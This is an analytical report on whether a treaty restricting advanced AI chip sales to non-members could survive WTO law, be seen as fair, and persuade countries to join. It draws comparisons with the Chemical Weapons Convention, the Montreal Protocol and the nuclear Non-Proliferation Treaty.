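China objected to how far American export controls go beyond international ones, rather than to export controls as such. It counted about 2,800 items on the American control list, compared with roughly 1,800 under international arrangements, in which it included the CWC. It also argued that Washington wanted to protect its lead, quoting an American statute that names leadership in science and technology as a goal. A control based on a broad treaty would avoid at least part of this complaint.

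The United States agreed to talks in January 2023 but maintained that national security raises "political matters not susceptible to review" by the WTO. Pagán (2023), the American ambassador to the WTO, repeated the point in a letter that let Taiwan join the talks. Taiwan had cited its 26 percent share of the world's semiconductor revenue in its request to join. Washington refused a similar request from Russia.

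China has expanded its complaint three times, most recently in January 2025. It could have asked for a panel of judges 60 days after its first request, but the case had not reached one as of spring 2026.

China may have held back because it could not enforce a victory. The United States has for years blocked every appointment to the WTO's highest court, the Appellate Body, which now has no members. Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* reports that it did so for the hundredth time in 2026. A government that loses before a panel can still appeal to this body, and the panel's ruling then has no legal force. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States did this in February after a panel ruled on its clean-energy tax credits. China may also worry about its own export controls. In December 2024 it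 responded to new chip rules by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and a strict ruling on security would have applied to that ban too.

If the Netherlands or Japan refused to sell to China under an AI treaty, China could take a trade case against them further than one against the United States. The European Union, Japan and China all belong to a substitute appeals arrangement, under which a case between them can end in a binding ruling.

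### Who decides what security requires

The security exception once seemed enough to settle such cases. In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States required licences for exports to some European countries and not others. The other governments considered only the security defence, declining to examine whether this broke the equal-treatment rule, and rejected the complaint by 17 votes to 1.

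In 2019 a WTO panel took a stricter view. Russia had blocked Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory and argued that no panel could review a decision it had taken for its security. According to *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), an online commentary that reproduces the main findings, the panel held that a government may largely decide for itself what its essential security interests are and what they require, but that a panel decides whether one of the listed situations exists. One of these is an emergency, which the panel defined as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state.

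The government must also act in good faith. It may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest, and its measure must at least be a plausible way to protect the interest it names. The further the situation is from war, the more precisely the government must explain that interest. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency.

The United States lost on the same point in December 2022, in cases about its steel and aluminium tariffs and origin labels on goods from Hong Kong. In each case, the panel found no emergency of the required kind. Kanth (2022) reported in *China initiates dispute at WTO over US sanctions in CHIPS Act* that Washington rejected the steel ruling and kept the tariffs.

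Jaffe therefore expects the United States to do better with the clause on military supplies. Reports that the Chinese military has obtained Nvidia chips would support its case. But Svetlicinii and Su (2024), in *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT*, read the clause as containing a "purpose test", under which the government must show that the goods are traded for military use. This is hard to show for a chip that could be used both to run a shopping site and to plan air strikes. No panel has yet applied the clause.

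The sale of H200s to China makes the American case harder to defend. A panel could reasonably ask why a chip that threatens American security can be sold there for a 25 percent fee. Washington could answer that the H200 is a generation old and that its buyers accept security conditions, but the fee does look like it serves a trade interest. Jaffe calls the whole dispute a close call.

### The shrimp case and conditional bans

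The WTO has ruled on a trade ban that countries could avoid by changing their policies. An American law banned shrimp imports from countries that the US government had not certified as protecting sea turtles, which drown in trawl nets. To be certified, most countries had to require their fishing fleets to use nets with an escape hatch for turtles. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the WTO.

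In October 1998 the WTO Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate purpose under the general exceptions. It ruled against the United States because of the way it had applied the ban:

- it had negotiated seriously with some exporting countries but not with others;
- it gave 14 countries around the Caribbean and western Atlantic three years to adapt, and the rest four months;
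- it made far greater efforts to transfer the technology to those 14;
- it demanded essentially its own programme without asking whether that suited local conditions;
- it gave applicants no formal hearing, no written reasons and no appeal.

The United States revised its procedures but kept the ban. Malaysia challenged it again and lost in 2001. According to the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP), the Appellate Body held that the United States had to negotiate in good faith but did not have to reach an agreement, because requiring one would have given every other country a veto. It also held that the ban was not arbitrary merely because the United States had set the standard alone.

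A chip treaty could meet these tests fairly easily. Its founders would have to invite every affected country to negotiate, give latecomers as long to adapt as everyone else, accept national rules that work equally well, and explain refusals. Several of the draft plans fall short. Belfield's agency would certify countries, but the plan describes no appeals procedure. If O'Keefe's alliance admitted only democracies, the UAE could complain that a country's form of government is a poor guide to whether it can keep track of its chips. Taiwan would have a similar complaint against any treaty open only to states.

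### Whether an open treaty would be on firmer ground

A treaty open to all would be easier to defend under the general exceptions than a national ban would. Its members could argue that they were protecting human life from dangerous AI, and the agreement of many governments would be some evidence that the danger is real. The Appellate Body expressly encouraged states to act together on the environment. The American controls are meant to hold back a military rival, so the exception for protecting human life fits them badly.

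The members would still have to show that refusing outsiders was necessary. If they could instead sell outsiders chips that report their location or cannot be linked into large clusters, a panel might find a complete ban excessive. A rule like the CWC's for Schedule 3 chemicals, which lets outsiders buy on conditions, would therefore be easier to defend legally.

A treaty ban could, though, be harder to defend under the security exception than a national ban. The United States can justify its own ban by citing tension with China and the Chinese military's interest in chips. A treaty ban would also apply to Brazil if it stayed out, and it would be hard to argue that chips for a Brazilian hospital supply a hostile army, or that a general fear of AI amounts to an emergency in relations with Brazil.

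The founders could remove most of the doubt in advance. If the UN Security Council ordered all states to stop selling to non-members, the WTO exception for UN Charter obligations would cover the refusal to sell, but any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the order. WTO members could also grant a waiver, as they did in 2003 for the Kimberley Process, under which participants trade rough diamonds only with each other to keep out stones that finance rebel armies. Taiwan trades under that scheme as Chinese Taipei. But WTO members usually decide by consensus, so China or India could block a waiver for chips.

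Nobody seems to have challenged the CWC's own ban at the WTO, although it has applied for 26 years to Israel and Egypt, both WTO members. In an OPCW overview written for a WTO book, Rautenbach and Kumar observe that the treaty's stated wish to promote free trade in chemicals fits the spirit of the GATT. That is true of trade among members, but it does not settle whether members may refuse to sell to outsiders. The ban has probably gone unchallenged because little trade is at stake. A similar ban on chips would affect more trade, so it cannot be expected to go unchallenged.

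The equal-treatment rule may also change. In October 2026 Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, called for reform of unconditional equal treatment, arguing that countries with very different trading relationships should not automatically be treated alike (IANS's *US Trade Representative calls for MFN reform, questions WTO* (2026)). If other governments agreed, a members-only chip trade would be much easier to defend. For now, an open treaty has the better legal case, provided it is open in practice and treats applicants fairly.

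### What governments object to

China objects to a limit on its development. In June 2026, days after BIS confirmed that its licence rules covered the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, China's commerce ministry told the United States to end its "discriminatory measures", according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls in the name of national security. In 2022, Chinese diplomats had complained that the United States "bullies other members" of the WTO into joining its controls.

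China weakens its complaint of discrimination by controlling exports itself. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that China is adding 40 products in AI, biotechnology and solar power to its export registration list. China objects more to being the target of controls than to controls in general, so a treaty that made it a founding member and also bound American companies could answer much of its complaint.

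India and Israel complained that the Diffusion Rule left them out of the group of favoured allies. Each was capped at 50,000 chips, which would have allowed Israel one chip for every 200 people and India one for every 29,000. The Carnegie Endowment expected India to reach its cap quickly because of its size, and recommended a higher one. Poland and Portugal also objected, and the European Commission argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

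Many developing countries have a more basic concern, which is that they have almost no advanced computing. In mid-2025 researchers at Oxford University found that only 32 countries hosted data centers specialised for AI. A policy that ranks countries by trustworthiness can then look like a way to exclude the rest for good, as the Carnegie Endowment recognised.

These governments have made their case at the United Nations. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. China drafted it and the United States supported it. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory" business environment for AI. The resolution is not binding, and the United States evidently did not think it ruled out chip controls, since it issued the Diffusion Rule six months later. But poor countries that are refused chips will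 quote that wording in their objections.

### The nuclear treaty and the chemical one

People who want to restrict chips often take the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as their model. Belfield calls the proposed Secure Chips Agreement "an NPT for AI". That name gives many governments reason to be wary of the agreement.

The nuclear treaty, in force since 1970, lets the five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep their weapons. All the others promise never to acquire any. In return, they may use civilian nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. The members extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, and all five still have nuclear weapons.

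India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to its prime minister, attacked the treaty in 1998 as "nuclear apartheid". In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear export controls, exempted India from its usual conditions. India got civilian nuclear trade without giving up its weapons, while countries that had agreed decades earlier not to build any received nothing extra.

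The CWC applies the same ban to every member. The United States and Russia, which had the largest stockpiles, had to destroy them under inspection and by a deadline. Both had finished by 2023, though years late. Members that refuse to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to Israel are asking it to accept a ban they have accepted themselves.

The draft AI agreements fall between these models. MIRI's training limit would bind American and Chinese companies like everyone else's, as the chemical ban does. But the same draft leaves the decisions to the United States and China, and the *Tentative Draft* reserves council seats for the same five countries that the nuclear treaty favours. Belfield's agreement would formally hold every country to the same standard, but Belfield also proposes that the United States and its allies run a joint project to train the most advanced AI models, which could replace private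 and national efforts. Brazil might then comply with every rule and still have no part in the project.

Buyers would also depend on suppliers more than in the nuclear case. Belfield notes that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A country that quarrels with the chip suppliers may therefore have no alternative but China, whereas it could usually find another nuclear supplier.

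### How well the proposed remedies work

A fair treaty would at least have to let any country join on equal terms. This would answer the complaint that Washington favors its friends, because any government could see what it must do to qualify. It would not help countries that cannot afford chips, and it would not by itself give members an equal vote. A council elected by region, with extra seats for the largest AI industries, would be closer to the OPCW's and easier to defend than one with permanent vetoes, though Washington and Beijing might refuse to join without a veto.

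**Guaranteed supply** would give members a firmer benefit than the CWC's promise of freer trade. A licence does not oblige Nvidia to ship chips, so the guarantee needs a reserve. The IAEA has kept a bank of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019 for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. A similar store of chips would work less well because the chips would soon be out of date. A reserve of running computers that members could use over a network would stay useful for longer if the operator replaced the chips regularly.

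The treaty organisation could share computing with the countries that have none. If it ran 10,000 H100s, which would cost about $310 million at 2025 prices, and divided the time equally among the 161 UN members outside the Oxford count, each would get about 544,000 chip-hours a year. That is more than three quarters of what a training run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP requires. With a limit that low, a modest fund could let every country train models fairly near the legal maximum.

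Without such a limit, the shared machine could not come close to providing enough computing power for the largest training runs. Belfield thought in 2024 that the largest run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents by 2030, at least a thousand times as many as the shared machine would have. The machine's users would also depend on whoever hosted it. Businesses in allied countries learned in June 2026 how quickly an American order could cut off access to a model. The organisation would therefore do better to run several sites in different countries and to prevent any one host from switching off the rest.

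Help with compliance costs would be inexpensive and would remove a real obstacle. As with chemicals, many governments would join slowly because they lacked lawyers and inspectors. Countries with no large clusters would have little to inspect, so most of the help could go to drafting laws and training customs officers. There is also a legal reason to offer the help to every country: the United States lost the shrimp case partly because it had helped some countries much more than others.

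**An appeal against refusal** would have to be quick. Kanth expected China's WTO case to take three or four years, and by then the chips in dispute would be several generations old. A treaty could require written reasons within 30 days and a decision by independent judges within 90. The supplier might have to show secret intelligence to the judges alone, as some national courts allow. A refused buyer would dislike that but would still have more protection than American licensing now gives.

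An appeal helps only a country that a supplier has treated worse than the rules allow, so it would not help a country that the rules themselves hold back.

### Equal rules and an unequal start

Rules that are the same for everyone can still preserve a lead. Suppose a treaty let every member increase its stock of chips by 10 percent a year. A country with 5 million chips could add 500,000, and a country with 5,000 could add 500. The first country would still have a thousand times as many chips as the second, and the gap would grow by about half a million chips in the first year.

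Under an equal quota that let each country add 100,000 chips a year, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to about 49 after one year. But 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion, which few of the countries the quota was meant to help could afford. The cap on world chip production in MIRI's draft would roughly preserve the distribution that existed when it took effect.

A limit on training makes the gap in chips between countries matter less. If nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a country with 5 million chips cannot use them to build a more powerful model than its neighbour with 5,000. It can still run far more copies of the models it has, which is a large economic advantage but threatens other countries' security less than a more powerful model would.

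Existing models would create the greater unfairness. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 times MIRI's limit. If the leaders could keep using everything they had trained before the treaty, while newcomers could not lawfully train anything on that scale, the starting date would separate leaders from newcomers much as 1 January 1967 separates nuclear-weapon states from the rest in the nuclear treaty, and India would certainly see the parallel.

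The countries leading in AI could give up their most powerful models, as the United States and Russia gave up their chemical weapons, but the models, unlike chemical weapons, earn money. A more likely bargain would let these countries keep the models under inspection and require them to sell access to every member at the same price from a fixed date. The date matters because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set no deadline for disarmament. The nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith, and more than half a century later they still have nuclear weapons.

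## When refusing to sell makes outsiders join: chemicals, ozone and chips compared

A ban on selling chips to non-members could be lawful and fair and still persuade no country to join. The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on selling certain chemicals to non-members seems to have persuaded few countries, except perhaps some with a chemical trade to protect. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used a similar ban with more success, and the differences between the two cases help show when a chip ban would work.

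### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The ozone layer in the upper atmosphere absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it. CFCs were cheap, stable and non-toxic, and companies used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989. At first it required members to halve their CFC production and use by 1998. Members later agreed to a complete phase-out instead, by the end of 1995 for rich countries and by 2010 for developing ones.

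Cuts by members alone might have achieved little, because companies could have moved production to countries outside the treaty and shipped the goods back. The treaty's trade rules, set out in UNEP's *Article 4* (UNEP is the United Nations Environment Programme), closed off this route in stages:

- from January 1990, members could not buy CFCs or halons (gases for fighting fires) from non-members;
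- from January 1993, members could not sell these gases to non-members either;
- by May 1993, members had to stop importing six kinds of product that contained the gases, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and aerosols;
- by 1994, members had to decide whether they could also ban goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as circuit boards.

The members dropped the last idea in 1993. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that a CFC solvent leaves no detectable trace on finished electronics, and that testing other goods would have cost far more than the benefit to the ozone layer was worth.

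Article 4 is more flexible than the CWC's trade rule, since members may trade with an outsider if they find that it obeys the treaty and reports its data. This provision helped Taiwan. Article 4 is stricter in one respect, because a member that has not accepted a later amendment counts as an outsider for the chemicals that the amendment added. South Korea broke this rule in 2008 and 2009, when it exported 55 tonnes of HCFCs, a milder replacement for CFCs, to a country that had not accepted the relevant amendment. UNEP records that the members found South Korea in breach and that it promised to stop.

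### Why South Korea joined while India and China waited

South Korea is the best evidence that the ozone treaty's trade rules changed a government's mind. In 1990 it made 52 percent of the CFCs it used, up from 36 percent a year earlier. It could probably have become self-sufficient, so a ban on buying CFCs from members would not have hurt it for long. But its electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs threatened its sales to the United States and Europe. South Korea joined on 27 February 1992, according to UNEP.

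South Korea thus joined partly because of a threat that would have been hard to carry out, as the members discovered the following year. The ban that Trager and colleagues proposed on goods made with AI from uncertified countries would be hard to enforce at customs for the same reason.

The OECD calls South Korea perhaps the most important case of the trade rules' influence, but it also lists other reasons to join, including public concern about ozone, financial aid and help with new technology. Joining also let South Korea protect its exports immediately and put off most of the cost of complying, because developing countries had ten extra years to comply. In 1994 it still used 15 percent more CFCs and halons than in 1986.

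India and China were harder to win over. They had nearly 40 percent of the world's people between them, and their use of CFCs was growing fast. Both made clear that they would join only if rich countries helped to pay. At a meeting in London in 1990, the members agreed to create a fund for this, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China.

Very few developing countries except Mexico had joined before that meeting, although the trade ban had been in the text since 1987, so the ban alone was evidently not enough to bring most of them in. Membership rose quickly afterwards and reached 163 by 1997. The 24 countries still outside had about 120 million people, and none was a significant producer. The OECD's explanation, which fits the order of events, is that money brought in the two largest countries and the ban then made it unwise for nearly everyone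 else to stay out.

### How a ban can tip countries into a treaty

The economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of why banning trade with non-members can work. Every country benefits from the ozone layer whether or not it helps to protect it, so each is tempted to leave the expense to others. A trade ban gives countries a separate reason to join, and that reason grows stronger as more countries join, because those still outside lose more trading partners.

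Imagine ten states. Complying with the treaty costs each of them 4, after subtracting whatever it gains from its own compliance. An outsider loses 1 for every member that will not trade with it. A state deciding whether to join then faces these costs:

| Other states already in | Cost of joining | Cost of staying out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | Stay out |
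| 4 | 4 | 4 | No difference |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | Join |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | Join |

Once more than four states have joined, the others do better by joining too. Each new member increases the trade that the remaining outsiders lose, so eventually all ten states join. With fewer members, states leave instead. If only three have joined, any of them can leave and lose 2 in trade rather than pay 4 to comply. The same ban can therefore lead to full membership or to none, depending on how many states join at the start.

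A treaty can avoid starting with too few members by setting a minimum number of ratifications before it takes effect. If the ten states set the minimum at six, each member would have five partners to lose, so it would lose 5 by leaving and only 4 by staying. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications, from countries that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986.

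Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Players could cooperate on trade and contribute to something that benefited everyone, and they voted on whether to make trade cooperation depend on contributing. Groups tried linking the two less often when it required a majority large enough to pass the tipping point than when one vote was enough, but their attempts succeeded more reliably and they earned more overall.

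Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, also studied real governments, using the dates on which they ratified the Montreal Protocol to estimate how they influenced one another. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, Wagner found that early members caused others to join because of the trade restriction. This is better evidence than rising membership alone, since the model allows for the benefits of membership growing over time anyway. But it infers motives from dates, and the new fund arrived in the same years as the bans, which makes their effects hard to separate.

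In *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024) applied a similar method to global environmental treaties from 1980 to 2020. Their simulations illustrate how treaties can reach full membership sooner when their rules give other countries more reason to join each time one does.

### Holdouts, payments and the cost of imposing a ban

Suppose one of the ten states values staying out at 12, perhaps because it wants the forbidden weapon. It never joins, because the other nine can make it lose at most 9. Israel and Egypt appear to be in this position on chemical weapons.

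Members could double the penalty to 2 for each partner, and the holdout would then join once more than six other states were members. Or they could keep the penalty at 1 and pay the holdout 4 to join. Neither the ban nor the payment would be enough alone, but together they are worth 13 once all nine other states are members, which is enough. This resembles what happened with India and China, except that they were worried about the cost of development, and money is less likely to persuade a government that believes it needs a weapon to survive.

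Cheaper technology also helped the ozone treaty. American industries found many affordable alternatives to CFCs after arguing that none existed. Texas Instruments, for example, changed how it made electronic goods so that circuit boards needed less cleaning, and saved over $300,000 a year. If compliance costs 2 instead of 4 in the model, a state gains by joining when more than two states are members.

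The model so far leaves out the harm a ban does to members, who lose sales and may face retaliation from outsiders. If a member loses s for each outsider it refuses to trade with, a state gains by joining only when the number of other members exceeds (4 + 9s) / (1 + s). This threshold is 4 when s is 0, as before, but rises to 6.5 when s is 1, so seven states must then be members before an eighth has reason to join. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that outsiders could credibly promise not to retaliate, and China's ban on exporting gallium and germanium to the United States suggests they are right.

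Members must also be willing to carry out the threat. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that penalties usually become less credible as they become more severe. The Montreal ban was an exception because members gained by keeping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. It also helped that the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so they had a new market to make up for the one the treaty closed.

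Nvidia would get no such compensation for lost sales, and it has already lobbied against American controls. But a government that fears what an outsider would do with the chips gains security by refusing to sell, so its threat to refuse is more credible than one made only to punish. Barrett also warns that a harsh trade penalty backing an unfair agreement would lack legitimacy and might only start a trade war.

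### Changing the model for chips

Counting members makes sense when every member is a possible supplier or customer, but it makes little sense for advanced chips. An outsider would lose nothing if Portugal refused to sell it any, because Portugal doesn't make them.

In the chip version of this example, there are still ten states and the compliance cost is still 4, but two states make good chips, seven only buy them, and the tenth is a rival that makes poorer chips. A buyer that can get no chips at all loses 9. If six buyers join but both good-chip producers stay out, the seventh buyer has no reason to join because it loses nothing by staying out. If both producers join and the rival sells nothing abroad, a buyer that stays out loses 9, which is more than the compliance cost, so every buyer does better to join whatever the other buyers do. If one producer stays out and can fill everyone's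 orders, buyers that stay out lose nothing.

Now let both producers join, and suppose the rival stays out with enough spare chips to meet the full needs of two buyers. The buyers still outside share these chips equally:

| Buyers still outside | Share of its needs each gets from the rival | Loss from staying out | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 29% | 6.4 | Join |
| 4 | 50% | 4.5 | Join |
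| 3 | 67% | 3.0 | Stay out |

Only four buyers join, because each one that does leaves more of the rival's chips for the others and so reduces the pressure on them to join. With CFCs, that pressure rose as more countries joined. If the rival could supply four buyers instead of two, each of the seven buyers would lose only 3.9 by staying out, and none would join. The treaty's founders would have to watch how many chips the rival could export, since a modest increase could make the penalty too small to bring buyers in.

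The rival would probably not split its chips equally, and it might demand political favours in return. But it can supply itself either way, so a ban puts much less pressure on it than on the buyers, and the treaty would have to offer it another reason to join.

### How few suppliers a ban would need

A small number of governments could make a chip ban work. In China, Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for AI computing before the American export controls, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Its serious competitors elsewhere, including Google and AMD, are also American. Taiwan makes most of the advanced processors. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory that feed data to an AI processor. The Netherlands matters because of ASML's lithography machines.

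These suppliers matter on different timescales. If the Netherlands stayed out of a treaty that the others had joined, another non-member could buy ASML's machines but would need years to build a working factory around them. If Taiwan stayed out, a non-member with its own processor design could go directly to TSMC, which takes around three months to turn a blank wafer into a finished chip on its older advanced processes, though the buyer would still have to find memory chips. A treaty would need to include the chip makers first to put immediate pressure on buyers. Adding the machine makers could then keep new factories from appearing later.

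The treaty should therefore enter into force once specified supplier countries have ratified it, rather than once a set number of countries have. Sixty ratifications would create almost no penalty for staying out if Taiwan and South Korea were not among them. The main suppliers could create nearly all of that penalty with five or six ratifications, although a treaty with so few members might look like a cartel.

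### What China could supply in 2026

China is the obvious rival supplier, and its output is growing. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025, and Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell below 60 percent, according to *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* (Tom's Hardware).

Huawei plans to sell its next processor, the Ascend 960, in 2027 and has been looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought forward the version for training models by nine months but admits it cannot make enough chips to meet demand.

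The shortage is mainly in memory. SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, makes Huawei's processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, enough for tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if SMIC made nothing else. But each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory. The news site Forkast reports that Huawei had procured enough memory for, theoretically, at most 1.6 million Ascend processors, and that the company might struggle to make even 1 million in 2026 without more foreign supplies.

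SMIC gets far fewer working processors from each wafer than TSMC does on similar processes, and it takes about eight months to produce a finished Ascend chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's in quality by three to four years through 2030. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese data-center chips five to ten years behind, so the two sources agree that there is a quality gap but differ on its size.

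China, the rival supplier in the model, currently has almost no chips to spare. Its own companies want more than Huawei can make, and every Ascend chip that goes to Malaysia is one that a Chinese laboratory cannot use. A ban by the main producers would therefore have nearly its full effect on most buyers today. Beijing might still export some chips that its own companies need in order to keep a few friendly governments out of the treaty.

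### Whether controls wear out their own lever

The objection is that refusing to sell chips gives the other side a reason to make its own. Controls would then weaken each year as the other side relied less on imported chips. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, reports that Chinese chip development has sped up as American controls have tightened. Some Chinese models now run on domestic chips, and developers have begun training some models on them too.

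Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London foreign policy institute, makes a broader argument. It calls the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint outdated, for three reasons:

- smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce;
- better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its cheap and highly competitive models;
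- countries increasingly gain from spreading AI through their economies, which often takes only small models.

Chatham House also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone that surprised American officials because Huawei had made it despite controls. The phone is weak evidence about AI chips because a phone processor is small and does not need high-bandwidth memory, which is what Huawei lacks most. DeepSeek is a better example, but algorithms that save computing power also help companies with far more chips, so they may not narrow the gap between those companies and DeepSeek.

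*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues instead that China is falling further behind. It generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei's computing output would still fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's to 4 percent and then 2 percent, because Nvidia is increasing its own output and improving its chips faster.

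The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of control. A ban on chips increases demand for Chinese replacements, while a ban on chip-making equipment makes those replacements harder to produce. The Council on Foreign Relations says equipment bans have kept SMIC at the older 7-nanometre process. If members withheld chips but sold the equipment, their leverage would fade quickly. Withholding both should make it last longer, which is a good reason for the draft by Scher and colleagues to treat equipment more strictly.

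It is also hard to tell how much of China's progress the controls caused. Beijing rejected most of the H200s Washington was willing to sell, so it evidently wants its own industry even when foreign chips are available. Relaxing the controls might slow Chinese production a little, but it probably would not end the drive for self-sufficiency.

How much the gap matters depends on what a treaty forbids. Chips equal to 4 percent of Nvidia's output would be far too little for a country that wants to lead in AI, but could be enough for one that only wants to break a low training limit. If an Ascend does half as much useful work as an H100, 2,000 of them could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and a million would be enough for 500 such clusters. The relative gap is therefore evidence that a ban would give outsiders a reason to join, but not that it could physically stop them from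 training a forbidden model.

### The three cases side by side

The ozone case also shows how a partial ban encourages smuggling. By 1997 smugglers were moving an estimated 20,000 tonnes of ozone-destroying chemicals a year, and for a time only cocaine had a higher street value in Miami. Owners of old air conditioners in rich countries still wanted CFCs, and factories could still lawfully make them for developing countries. Dealers could pass off new gas as recycled gas, which members could trade freely. The members responded in 1997 by agreeing to license all imports and exports.

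A chip treaty would give smugglers similar cover, because members would still buy large numbers of chips that someone could divert. A smuggled chip also does more lasting damage, because it can work for years, while a canister of CFCs is used up once it has refilled some air conditioners.

| | Schedule 2 chemicals | CFCs | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the penalty** | Small for most countries; Taiwan imported about US$60,000 worth a year | Large for some exporters; South Korea's electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion | Large for countries that want advanced AI, smaller for others |
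| **Number of suppliers** | Many | Several, with the main ones inside the treaty by the early 1990s | One to three companies at many steps |
| **Substitutes** | Home production, if the market is big enough for a plant | Often cheap, which made joining easier | Scarcer and weaker Chinese chips, which make staying out easier |
| **How long the good lasts** | Industry uses it up and must reorder | It leaks or runs out, and old equipment needs refills | Several years, though newer chips overtake it |
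| **Ease of smuggling** | Fairly easy to hide among errors in trade records | Easy to disguise as recycled gas | Easy to ship, but serial numbers and location checks could expose it |
| **Military value of staying out** | High for a few states in conflict, low for most | Almost none | Potentially very high for the leading powers, low for most |

Losing access to chips would hurt a country more than the CWC's trade bans do, and chips have fewer suppliers than chemicals or ozone-depleting substances, so a ban could put real pressure on ordinary buyers. But chips last for years, so an outsider with full data centers would feel little at first and could use the time to find another supplier. An outsider with no chips would feel the ban immediately, though it would also be the least able to build dangerous AI.

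Substitutes helped the ozone treaty. Its members wanted everyone to stop using CFCs, so a cheap replacement served their purpose even if an outsider invented it. But an outsider that developed its own replacement for Nvidia chips could do what an AI treaty was trying to prevent.

Countries also had no military reason to stay out of the ozone treaty. South Korea could give up CFCs without worrying that North Korea would gain an advantage by keeping them. A government deciding whether to limit its AI would have to consider what its rivals might do, as Israel did with chemical weapons. A chip ban may outweigh that concern for Brazil or the UAE, but probably not for China, which would be weighing its position against the United States.
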